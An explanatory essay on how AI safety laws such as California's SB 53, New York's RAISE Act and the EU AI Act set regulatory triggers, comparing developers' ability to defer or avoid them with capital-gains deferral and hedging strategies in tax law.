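# How to Design AI Regulatory Triggers That Developers Cannot Defer or Avoid

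## What AI rules are triggered by today

A regulatory trigger is the fact or event that makes a legal duty apply. In many towns, a homeowner must get a building permit before adding a room, and the construction work triggers that duty. Property tax on the same house is due every year, whether or not the owner builds anything, because its trigger is the date.

Laws on advanced AI contain duties of both sorts, and the most visible ones resemble the permit. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it makes the model available to outsiders (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company that finishes training in March and opens the model to customers in October must therefore publish the report by October. If it had kept the model for its own engineers, it would never have had to publish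 that report, although other duties in the statute might still have applied.

Income tax has used rules of this kind for a century. Under *realization*, an owner owes tax on an asset's rise in value only when she sells or exchanges it (the realization event). Someone who bought shares for $100 and now holds them at $1,000 owes nothing on the $900 gain until she sells. Under *mark-to-market*, the owner owes tax on the change in the asset's value each period, whether or not she has sold. The same investor would owe tax every year the shares rose, and someone would have to value them each time.

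Tax is a useful comparison because an investor decides when to sell an asset, just as a developer decides when to release a model, and both can keep benefiting from what they hold in the meantime. *Deferral* means postponing a trigger, and with it the duty or tax, while keeping the benefit of the asset or model. *Avoidance* means lawfully arranging matters so that the trigger never occurs, unlike *evasion*, which breaks the law. The comparison is imperfect because the treasury still receives late tax, and interest can make up for the delay, whereas a regulator may receive a late safety report after the harm it concerns has happened.

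A *gate* is a duty that a developer must meet before taking a particular action, as with a building permit. A *periodic duty* recurs on fixed dates regardless of what the developer has released, as with mark-to-market accounting.

### Where a duty can attach in a model's life

A large AI model starts with *pretraining*. The developer runs a very large data set through the model for weeks or months and adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the *training compute*, which lawmakers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A legal duty could take effect when the run begins, when the compute passes a set figure, or when the run ends. California chose the beginning. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model above the compute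 threshold, and it includes compute that the person only "intends to use". The law therefore covers a company that plans to exceed the threshold as soon as training starts, well before the model is ready to sell.

After pretraining, developers train the model further through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and *fine-tuning*, which uses a smaller and more selective data set. SB 53 adds the operations from both to those of the original run. A model that was below the threshold at the end of pretraining can therefore cross it months later, so a developer has to keep counting operations to know its legal position.

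*Distillation* is harder to classify. The developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model picks up much of the larger one's behaviour for a fraction of the compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) and pruning (deleting some of them) have a similar effect. A law based only on the compute used to make each model may miss models produced in these ways. New York's original frontier law explicitly covered distilled models until the legislature removed that language in March 2026.

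By this stage, the developer's own staff or systems may already be using the model without offering it to outsiders, which is called *internal deployment*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because the system is already performing tasks and producing value. The paper describes internal systems that run with fewer safeguards than public ones and with access that no customer would get, such as permission to change the company's code or launch training runs. It also cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. A developer can therefore start to benefit commercially from a model while customers, journalists and outside researchers are unable to examine it.

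California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. This excludes use by a developer's own staff, which both states address in separate clauses. New York's bill as first filed in 2025, available from the New York State Senate, defined "deploy" more broadly, as using a frontier model or making it available to others.

A *limited preview* gives a few outsiders access to a model before everyone else. Under SB 53, this counts as deployment unless the "primary purpose" of the access is developing or evaluating the model. A developer therefore triggers the public report by giving access to ten paying customers who use the model in their own business, but not by giving it to a testing firm that spends a month looking for dangerous capabilities. In many real previews, customers both do useful work with the model and send back comments, so whether the report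 is required depends on which purpose is considered primary.

*Public release* can mean selling access over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or it can mean publishing the weights, which nobody can undo. Other events can also be triggers. SB 53 requires a new report when the developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. A serious incident starts a deadline for reporting it. In New York, a large developer must renew its registration when ownership of a model is transferred, which is the closest trigger in current AI law to a sale in tax law.

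These stages are less orderly in practice than the list suggests. Developers retrain models that are already in service and distil new ones from them. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems in particular can change continuously, because no customer needs a stable version. A duty that applies to "a new model" depends on someone being able to tell when one model ends and the next begins.

### Which models and which companies

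Most of the duties apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The American threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, no model on the market had crossed it at the time, and xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold, and New York, Illinois and the drafters of the federal bills followed. The Center sees no strong technical basis for the threshold and wants Congress to replace it with a definition based on capability.

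The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, ten times lower, and crossing it has a different legal effect. A general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer may rebut the presumption by demonstrating that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Whether 10^25 is the right threshold is disputed. The Act also lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, even if the model is below the threshold.

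Which rules apply also depends on the size of the company. In California a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and report on risks from internal use. A smaller developer with an equally large model has none of these duties. It must publish a short report at release, covering such things as languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially misleading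 statements about catastrophic risk. A threshold at which obligations jump like this, giving developers a reason to stay just below it, is called a *notch*.

Congress has been moving towards a test that counts spending as well as revenue. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, also put its "large" tier at more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, which the states do not. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026)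 describes as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft. Under this bill, a developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for "very large" are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

The two tests can classify the same company differently. Suppose a laboratory and a software company have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the laboratory earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years, it would be large under the House bill but not in California. If the software company had revenue of $600 million a year and spent $900 million on AI over three years, it would be large in California but not under the House bill.

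The measuring period also affects how soon a developer is covered. California uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer whose 2026 revenue passes $500 million in March becomes large on January 1, 2027, about nine months later. The House bill repeats its test on the first day of every month. Both count the revenue of affiliates, which stops a company from splitting itself up to stay under the threshold, but they define affiliates differently. California includes control "directly or indirectly", while the House bill mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but developers could exploit it.

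All of these figures can be changed, but the rules differ on who can change them and in which direction. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself, through a delegated act. California's Department of Technology must assess the state's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can act on them. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered and whether a developer could know before training begins that it will be. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 that first appeared at the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make. Under the House bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. This power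 would help if a growing number of harmless models crossed the thresholds, but not if better methods let developers build dangerous models below them.

### What is in force

As of December 2026, only two of these regimes bind anyone. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

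Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's statute in many respects. The amendment removed a requirement that a model's training compute cost at least $100 million. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

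Illinois joined California and New York on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two states' laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond California and New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement does not start until January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

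The federal texts are still proposals. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, 2026, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending. Its passage would change everything described above, because the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for frontier-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The July bill sets no end date for this bar, whereas the June draft would have limited its freeze on state laws to three years.

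Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026 with an essay by Amodei, proposes a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An aircraft maker may fly a prototype with its own crew under experimental permission long before the type is certified to carry passengers. Legislators who turn this idea into an AI statute will have to decide whether a model needs its certificate before training, before staff use or only before release. That choice determines how much a developer could do while putting off the test.

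The table sets out the laws and the pending bill. The federal row follows the July text, since that is the version before Congress.

| Law or bill, and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who controls its timing | One-off duties | Recurring duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**: duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2, 2025 | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; training compute above 10^25 FLOP for the presumption of systemic risk | The developer, for both market date and size of training; the Commission, when it designates a model itself | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it; report on the model when it reaches the market (for signatories of the Code of Practice) | Reassess risk when capabilities change materially; report serious incidents throughout the model's life |
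| **California SB 53**: in force since January 1, 2026 | Starting to train a model above 10^26 operations; making it available to a third party; $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | The developer, except for incidents and calendar dates | Public report at each new or substantially modified deployment; incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Yearly review of the safety framework; summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies |
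| **New York RAISE Act**, as amended: takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus a filing requirement for large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state | The developer for release; the calendar for renewals | Public report at deployment; incident report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger; initial disclosure statement | Yearly framework review; internal-use summaries every three months, or on a schedule that the state office accepts; new disclosure statement at least every two years |
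| **Illinois SB 315**: takes effect January 1, 2027, with the audit duty from 2028 | As in California: 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue tier | The developer for release; the calendar for audits | Public report for new frontier models; incident reports | Yearly independent audit |
| **Great American AI Act draft**, carried forward in part by the **FRONTIER Act**: pending in the House | Training above 10^26 operations; deployment; revenue and AI spending over 36 months | The developer for release; the calendar, outside assessors and the Commerce Department for much of the rest | Public report at deployment; incident report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Yearly audit and registration; internal-use summaries every three months; for very large developers, an outside assessment at least every six months |

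### Who sets the date

All three states and the House bill require developers to publish a report when they release a model. Of all the duties, this is the one whose timing developers most clearly control, because they choose the release date. The House bill even allows a small deferral. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may delay the public report until the first ordinary release, provided that it sends the report to the Under Secretary immediately.

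Incident reporting requirements start from an event the developer did not choose, but their wording determines whether the developer can still influence when the deadline starts. California allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. A company that is slow to conclude that a puzzling event meets the definition might argue that it has not yet discovered one. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one did, so the developer gains no time by delaying its determination.

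Developers can change the schedule for some calendar duties. Under all three texts, large developers must provide a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. In California, a developer may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York and the House bill require the government's agreement to any such change, which gives the regulator, rather than the developer, control of the date.

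From January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the rule covers development, a company cannot avoid it by holding back a release, though it might by keeping the work out of New York. The statement gives the state only the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. Kwon and Casper, who compared the frameworks as they stood in January 2026, observed that registration identifies the developers but not the systems they run internally. California has no registration, so its officials must learn by other means who has started a training run above the threshold.

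The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would give developers the least control over when reports are due. A very large developer would have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization, which would decide how often to report, with no more than six months between reports. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the suspension would also cover later models that the developer trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This would cover distilled models only after an emergency order, and a distilled model below the compute threshold would still need no report of its own at release.

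GovAI has noted that frontier AI companies have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and the UK, or not released them there at all. Delays can have commercial or technical causes as well as legal ones, so they aren't evidence of avoidance on their own, but they do show that companies can and do change release dates. Which of these triggers can a developer postpone while it continues to use the model, and which can it avoid ever meeting?

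## How taxpayers postpone and avoid a taxable event

How far people will go to postpone a tax or a duty depends on what the delay is worth to them.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into shares that grow by 8% a year and pay no dividends, and the tax on gains is 20%. After 20 years the shares are worth $4.66 million. If she sells then, she owes 20% of the $3.66 million gain, about $732,000, and keeps $3.93 million. If she had instead sold shares every year to pay tax on that year's gain, her money would have grown at 6.4% a year and reached $3.46 million. Waiting leaves her about $470,000 better off, even though the tax rate is the same.

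The difference comes from keeping the tax money invested for longer. Under the yearly tax, she pays $16,000 at the end of the first year. Under realization, that $16,000 stays in her account and earns a return for another 19 years. David Schizer, in *Realization as Subsidy* (1998), compares this to an interest-free loan from the government. Deferral also has the same effect as a lower tax rate. Her $1 million grows to $3.93 million after tax in 20 years, which is equivalent to an annual return of 7.08%. The tax has therefore reduced her 8% return by 0.92 percentage points, an effective yearly rate of about 11.5%.

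The benefit of deferring tax also grows faster than the length of the delay. In Schizer's own example, $100 grows at 12.5% a year and the tax rate is again 20%. Compared with yearly taxation, taxing the gain only at realization leaves the investor $5.04 better off after six years, $20.41 after ten and $70.43 after fifteen.

An owner who controls timing can also sell her losing investments at once to claim the deduction while holding on to the winners. Schizer considers an investment with even odds of paying $100 or nothing, which would be worth $50 without tax. If the investor can deduct a loss immediately but defer the tax on a gain for five years, the investment is worth $52.26 at an interest rate of 10%, so she is better off than if there were no tax. American limits on the use of losses reduce this advantage, though Schizer doubts that they eliminate it.

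Now suppose that after ten years, with her shares worth $2.16 million, the first investor finds a better investment. To switch, she must sell, pay about $232,000 in tax and start again with $1.93 million. If she plans to cash out ten years later either way, the new investment has to earn almost 8.7% a year to match the 8% she already gets. At 8.5% she would finish with $3.87 million, less than the $3.93 million she would get by staying, so she keeps the worse investment. Tax lawyers call this *lock-in*, which means holding on to something only because giving it up would trigger a tax or duty. While she waits, the government collects no tax from her and the better business doesn't get her money.

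### How delay becomes permanent

In the United States, the investor may never have to pay the tax, because when an owner dies, the tax basis of her assets (the starting value from which the law measures a gain) resets to their market value. If the investor dies after 20 years, her heirs can sell the shares for $4.66 million and owe no income tax on the $3.66 million gain, although a large estate may owe estate tax. This strengthens lock-in, because an owner who sells before death pays a tax that her family could otherwise avoid. If she expects to hold until death and is thinking of switching after ten years, she needs the new investment to earn about 9.2% a year.

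An owner who needs money in the meantime can borrow. A loan is not income, since the borrower has to repay it. To spend $500,000 in year ten, the investor could sell about $560,000 of shares and pay $60,000 in tax, or borrow $500,000 against the shares and pay no tax. After her death, her heirs can sell enough shares at the new basis to repay the loan, and the $60,000 never falls due. She does have to pay interest and find a lender willing to accept the asset as security. Listed shares usually qualify, but the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Capital Gains Taxation and Deferral* (2022) notes that owners of sports teams often cannot borrow against them.

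The Penn Wharton brief attributes lock-in to the time value of money and the reset at death. It adds that when interest rates are low, the time value matters little and the reset is the main way to avoid the tax. With other triggers too, if a duty can only be postponed, the regulator loses some time, but if waiting long enough eliminates the duty, the owner has a reason never to trigger it. For example, a duty that starts at release would never apply to a model that a developer used internally for a year, then replaced and retired.

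### Selling without a sale

By the 1990s, owners of listed shares could also get the economic result of a sale without selling their shares. In a *short sale against the box*, an owner borrows shares identical to her own from a broker and sells the borrowed ones. Suppose she held 10,000 shares worth $100 each. After the short sale she had $1 million in proceeds, still held her 10,000 shares and owed the broker 10,000 shares. If the price then rose to $130, her shares gained $300,000 and her debt grew by the same amount. The changes also cancelled if the price fell, so she no longer gained or lost from the share price, just like someone who had sold. But because she had sold only borrowed shares, she owed no tax until she used her own to repay the broker, and if she died first, the gain was never taxed.

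Estée Lauder made a short sale of this kind in 1995 with shares in her family's cosmetics company. The family carried it out through the company's initial public offering and also issued hybrid securities called TRACES, according to Frank and Pozzi's *Effective "Estée-te" Tax Planning through Financial Engineering* (2007). The deal drew wide publicity, and reform proposals followed. *Tax Section Report 868*, which Dimon and Paul wrote for the New York State Bar Association in March 1996, supported a proposal against such sales but warned that its unclear scope would create costly uncertainty for deals it was never meant to reach.

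In 1997 Congress enacted section 1259 of the tax code, the *constructive sale* rule, which covers transactions made after June 8 of that year, according to Counsel Stack's *26 U.S.C. § 1259*. The rule creates a *deemed event*, an event that the law treats as having happened because something equivalent has. An owner who gets rid of "substantially all" of her risk of loss and opportunity for gain owes tax at once, as if she had sold. A perfect hedge therefore no longer postponed the tax, and planners had to leave the owner with a little of the risk to avoid the rule.

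The usual answer was a *collar*. *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging* (Gentry and Schizer, 2003) gives the example of an owner whose stock trades at $100. She buys the right to sell it at $95 and sells someone else the right to buy it at $115, so she can lose at most $5 a share and gain at most $15. Tax practitioners generally believed that a band this wide kept the owner outside section 1259, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supported them in a 2003 ruling. The ruling concerned a three-year contract on a stock trading at $20. The owner received cash in advance and bore no loss below $20. She kept the gain between $20 and $25, plus a fifth of any gain above $25. The IRS found no constructive sale because the number of shares she would deliver could still vary significantly.

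How closely such a contract resembles a sale depends on the stock. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes how Thomas Brennan measured this with *delta*, the amount by which a contract's value changes when the stock moves by one dollar. A contract with a delta of one tracks the stock perfectly. For the contract in the ruling, Brennan calculated a delta of 0.465 for a very steady stock and 0.806 for a very volatile one. The same $20-to-$25 band therefore left the owner of the steady stock with a real stake, but the owner of the volatile stock with much less of one. Owners of volatile stocks are also the most likely to want such a contract. The fixed safe harbour was easy to apply, but it gave the most relief where the contract most resembled a sale.

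The government did win against one version of the plan. A company controlled by the billionaire Philip Anschutz used similar contracts and also lent about 95% of the underlying shares to the other party. The Tax Court found that the contracts and the share loans together amounted to an ordinary sale of the lent shares, and an appeals court agreed. The Tax Court relied on the older and vaguer doctrine of ownership, and read Section 1259, the specific rule Congress had written, as not applying to the deal.

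### Why similar wording worked better in section 1260

In 1999 Congress used nearly the same language against a different plan. Hedge funds trade constantly, so their investors owe tax each year, mostly at the higher rates for short-term gains. *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps* (Brennan and Schizer 2024) describes how banks helped investors avoid this. An investor signed a *forward contract* to buy an interest in the fund from a bank several years later, at a price fixed at signing. The contract gave her the fund's gains and losses, but she owed no tax until it ended, and then she paid the lower long-term rate. The bank bought the fund interest to cover its promise, and because tax law treats securities dealers differently, its loss on the contract offset its taxable income from the fund.

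Section 1260, the *constructive ownership* rule, applies when such a contract gives the investor "substantially all" of the fund's risk and reward. It taxes part of the gain at ordinary rates and adds an interest charge for the years of deferral. In principle, an investor could avoid either section 1259 or section 1260 by leaving part of the return out of the contract. *Frictions as a Constraint on Tax Planning* (Schizer 2001) compared the two rules and found that investors commonly did this under section 1259 but rarely under section 1260.

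Schizer's explanation is that dealers could not supply the contract investors would have needed. A bank that writes a collar on listed shares protects itself by selling some of those shares short and adjusting the amount as the price moves. A hedge fund interest has no public market, so the bank cannot sell it short, and it can usually withdraw money only on certain dates. The bank can buy a whole interest and hold it against a forward contract, but it has no practical way to hedge a contract on part of the return. Schizer calls such obstacles *frictions*, meaning costs or constraints outside the rule itself that make avoiding it unattractive. Other frictions include transaction costs and accounting rules.

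*The General Theory of Tax Avoidance* (1986) uses economic theory to argue that, in a perfect capital market, a clever taxpayer could eliminate all tax on income from capital with a few standard methods. It attributes the revenue that governments do collect to less astute taxpayers and imperfect markets. On this view, the wording of a tax rule explains only part of its success, and a legislator who copies the wording into a setting without those obstacles to avoidance may get a much weaker rule.

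Section 1260's success did not fully last. Schizer (2002) reported in a follow-up article, *Frictions and tax-advantaged hedge fund returns*, that investors were already seeking the same returns through insurance policies and offshore corporations. Hedge funds later turned to *basket options*. Brennan and Schizer give a simplified version of one that GWA, a fund run by George Weiss, bought from Deutsche Bank. GWA paid $10 for a 12-year option to buy, for $90, a basket of securities then worth $100. An ordinary option would have protected GWA from further losses if the basket fell below $90. This one ended if the basket fell to $97, unless GWA put in more money. If it ended, the bank kept $3 of GWA's $10 to cover the loss and returned the other $7. GWA therefore bore the losses as well as the gains, much as if it had bought the basket with borrowed money.

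The contract fell outside section 1260, which covers derivatives on an interest in a "pass-thru entity", such as a fund that the law taxes as a partnership. A basket of securities in a bank's account is not an entity. Planners had also switched to ordinary securities, which the bank could easily buy and hold, and so avoided the friction that had protected the rule. Congress had given the Treasury power to extend section 1260 by regulation, but as of 2024 the Treasury had not used it. *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article on derivatives and tax regulation, attributes more than $6 billion in lost revenue to this inaction.

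GWA eventually lost under general principles of ownership, as Anschutz had. In *GWA, LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court ruled that the contracts were not options and that GWA in substance owned the securities, whose trading it had directed daily or even hourly. The IRS had increased the fund's income for 2009 and 2010 by more than $500 million. Another hedge fund firm, Renaissance Technologies, had reportedly settled a similar dispute for about $7 billion in 2021. The IRS had first identified such deals as abusive in 2010, 15 years before the judgment against GWA. Cases like this are one reason some tax scholars, including David Weisbach, prefer broad anti-abuse standards to lists of forbidden transactions.

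### What 61 hedging deals cost

Frictions are hard to measure because most tax planning is private, but Gentry and Schizer collected 61 deals that took place in public from 1993 to 2001. The deals were worth $24.4 billion, and in each one an owner of appreciated shares hedged them by issuing a security to investors. In 37 deals the owner was a public company, and the other 24 used trusts or banks, typically on behalf of wealthy individuals.

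Most of the deals used a security called DECS. Suppose a company owns shares that cost it $20 and now trade at $100. It issues a five-year security for $100 that pays 6% interest a year. At the end, if the share price is below $100, investors receive one share or its value in cash. If the price is between $100 and $120, they receive $100. Above $120, they receive $100 plus 83% of the excess. The company gets its cash at the start and no longer bears the risk of a fall below $100. It keeps any gain between $100 and $120 and a small part of any gain above that, which tax lawyers thought was enough to avoid section 1259. At least 33 of the 61 deals, with about two thirds of the money, came after Congress passed the rule, although the stock market boom of the late 1990s also gave owners more gains to protect.

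Gentry and Schizer ran an event study to find out what these deals cost. They estimated how each underlying stock normally moved with the market and looked for unusual changes around the announcement and the issue. The stocks fell by an average of 1.62% over the three days from the announcement, which was not statistically significant, and by 3.33% over two days around the issue, which was. Together, the drops add up to about 5% of the value of the shares the owner was trying to protect, and underwriters usually took another 3% in fees.

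The value of deferral was often not much greater. Gentry and Schizer estimated it as a percentage of the stock's value for a company taxed at 35%. The figures below are for shares with a zero basis, which benefit most from deferral.

| Length of deferral | Value at a 5% discount rate | Value at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 5 years | 7.6% | 13.3% |
| 10 years | 13.5% | 21.5% |
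| 30 years | 26.9% | 33.0% |

A five-year deferral worth 7.6% would not cover costs of 8%. But an owner who sells a large block of shares on the public market also pays fees and pushes down the price. Earlier research that Gentry and Schizer cite found fees of 5% to 6.7% for large public sales, and larger price falls on announcement. The hedge may therefore have cost no more than such a sale.

Investors seem to have thought the deals worthwhile. When a public company announced one, its share price rose by an average of 0.88% that day. Tax probably doesn't explain all of this rise. The median deal was worth only 2.64% of the issuing company's equity, so even a benefit of 13% of the hedged stock would be about a third of 1% of the company's value. Shareholders may also have been glad that the company was raising cash or getting out of an overpriced stock, and Gentry and Schizer could not separate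 these reasons.

The study's main limitation is that it omits private hedges, the closest alternative to public ones. An owner can arrange a private hedge with a dealer, who spreads the trades over several days without telling the market in advance. There is no systematic data on such deals, though Liberty Media disclosed that it had hedged $3.2 billion of stock with public securities and $9.2 billion through private contracts. Gentry and Schizer also lacked data on the owners' tax bases, and they could observe only owners who went ahead, not those deterred by the costs. The results therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that public hedging was costly enough to push owners towards private deals, although some still hedged publicly.

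### Four tests for a trigger

This history suggests four questions to ask about any trigger, in tax or elsewhere. Who controls its timing? Can someone get the same benefit through another act that avoids the trigger? How burdensome is it to switch to that act? Can an outsider see the event?

Control is the easiest to judge. A shareholder decides when to sell and a developer decides when to release a model, but neither decides when a calendar year ends. Control over timing does little harm by itself, though. A homeowner decides when to build an extra room, and permit rules still work because she cannot have the room without building it.

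Unlike someone who needs building work, an owner of shares can get most of the benefit of a sale without selling, through a loan, a short sale or a collar. Drafters therefore have to identify what people want from the act that triggers the duty and then look for other ways of getting it. For an AI model, the benefit might be revenue from customers or the work the model does for its own developer.

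A drafter who finds a substitute may want to treat it as the same event, as Congress did in section 1259, but must then define how similar the substitute has to be. Brennan and Schizer show how a numerical test can fail, using a contract in which a coin toss the next day decides whether the taxpayer is the buyer or the seller. Before the toss, the contract's delta is about zero, so by that measure it does not resemble owning the asset. If the toss gives her the wrong position, she cancels the contract and tries again until she gets the position she wants. A test that measures a model once, on a date the developer can predict, would have the same weakness.

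The cost of switching to a substitute, a type of friction, determines how many people use it. Brennan and Schizer note that a reform succeeds when people accept the tax. If they instead adopt a more elaborate version of the same plan, the government collects no extra revenue and the planning wastes more money than before. A small additional cost can therefore be worse than none. Frictions can also disappear, as they did with basket options, so someone needs to check periodically that any friction a rule relies on still exists. For AI developers, these frictions might include lost sales from holding a model back, or the expense of training in another place or by another method.

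Visibility matters for both the triggering event and its substitutes. Anyone can see a public product launch, but few outsiders will know about a training run unless the law makes the developer report it. In tax, the visible deals cost their owners the most. When individuals hedged through trusts, the underlying stock fell by an average of 2.45% over the day before and the day of the announcement, apparently because investors suspected that an insider wanted to exit. When companies hedged, the stock rose by 0.26% over those two days but fell by 1.53% over the next two, so timing may explain part of the difference. Public disclosure can therefore discourage such deals by itself, but it also gives people a reason to look for private alternatives, which a regulator will find harder to police.

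A trigger is easiest to postpone or avoid when the person it applies to controls the timing and has a cheap, private substitute for the triggering event. Owners of listed shares had both in the 1990s. The original hedge fund contracts had no cheap substitute, which was enough to make section 1260 work for a time.

### Where the comparison fails

AI developers probably gain less from avoiding regulation than taxpayers gain from avoiding tax. A capital gains tax can take a fifth of a fortune, whereas a transparency report takes a large developer some staff time and may cause some embarrassment. Few companies would delay a profitable product to avoid that. They would have a much stronger motive if they needed a licence or had to pass a test that the model might fail. A developer also loses more by waiting than an investor does. An investor keeps the whole return on her shares while she holds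 them, but a developer that keeps a model to itself gives up customers and gets only the benefits of using it internally.

Frontier developers, however, are few and can afford good lawyers. Capital gains revenue comes partly from the many ordinary investors who never try to minimise their taxes. An AI rule covers no comparable group, because most of the companies subject to it can plan as well as the Lauder family could.

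The most serious difference is that interest can make up for late tax but not for a late safety report. Section 1260 relies on interest, as does the economist Alan Auerbach's proposed look-back tax, which would charge sellers for the benefit of having waited. The government could still collect on GWA's 2009 profits after a judgment in 2025, but no later payment would undo a disaster that a model had already helped someone cause. Taxing assets every year would avoid the delay, but governments rarely do it because many assets are hard to value and owners may lack the cash to pay. An AI regulator has more reason than a tax authority to accept comparable difficulties.

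A regulator may want a developer to delay a public release, because outsiders then have less opportunity to misuse the model and the developer has more time to find and fix its faults. Lock-in, by contrast, keeps an investor in the wrong shares, which hurts the economy and brings the treasury nothing. Whether a delayed release is harmless depends on what the developer does with the model in the meantime. A charge on every month between the end of training and release would fall equally on a company that spent those months testing the model and on one that was already using it on its own code.

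## Testing a trigger based on training compute

Nearly all the laws described above use training compute to decide which models they cover. To test whether developers can postpone or avoid that trigger, a drafter first needs to know how to count the training operations, because two people counting in good faith can get totals for the same model that fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

### Estimating the compute

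A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In training, each token takes about six operations for every parameter in use: two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. This gives the standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula uses *active* parameters because many large models switch on only some of their weights for any given token.

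Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 operations, which is more than five times the EU threshold and a little over half the American one. The developer then distils this model into a smaller one with 30 billion active parameters, which it trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

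The developer knows both inputs before training starts, so it can do the sum in advance. Outsiders usually have to guess them.

### What each law counts

The formula describes one training run, but a finished model usually depends on several. There is no agreed standard for which runs to include, according to the law review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning.

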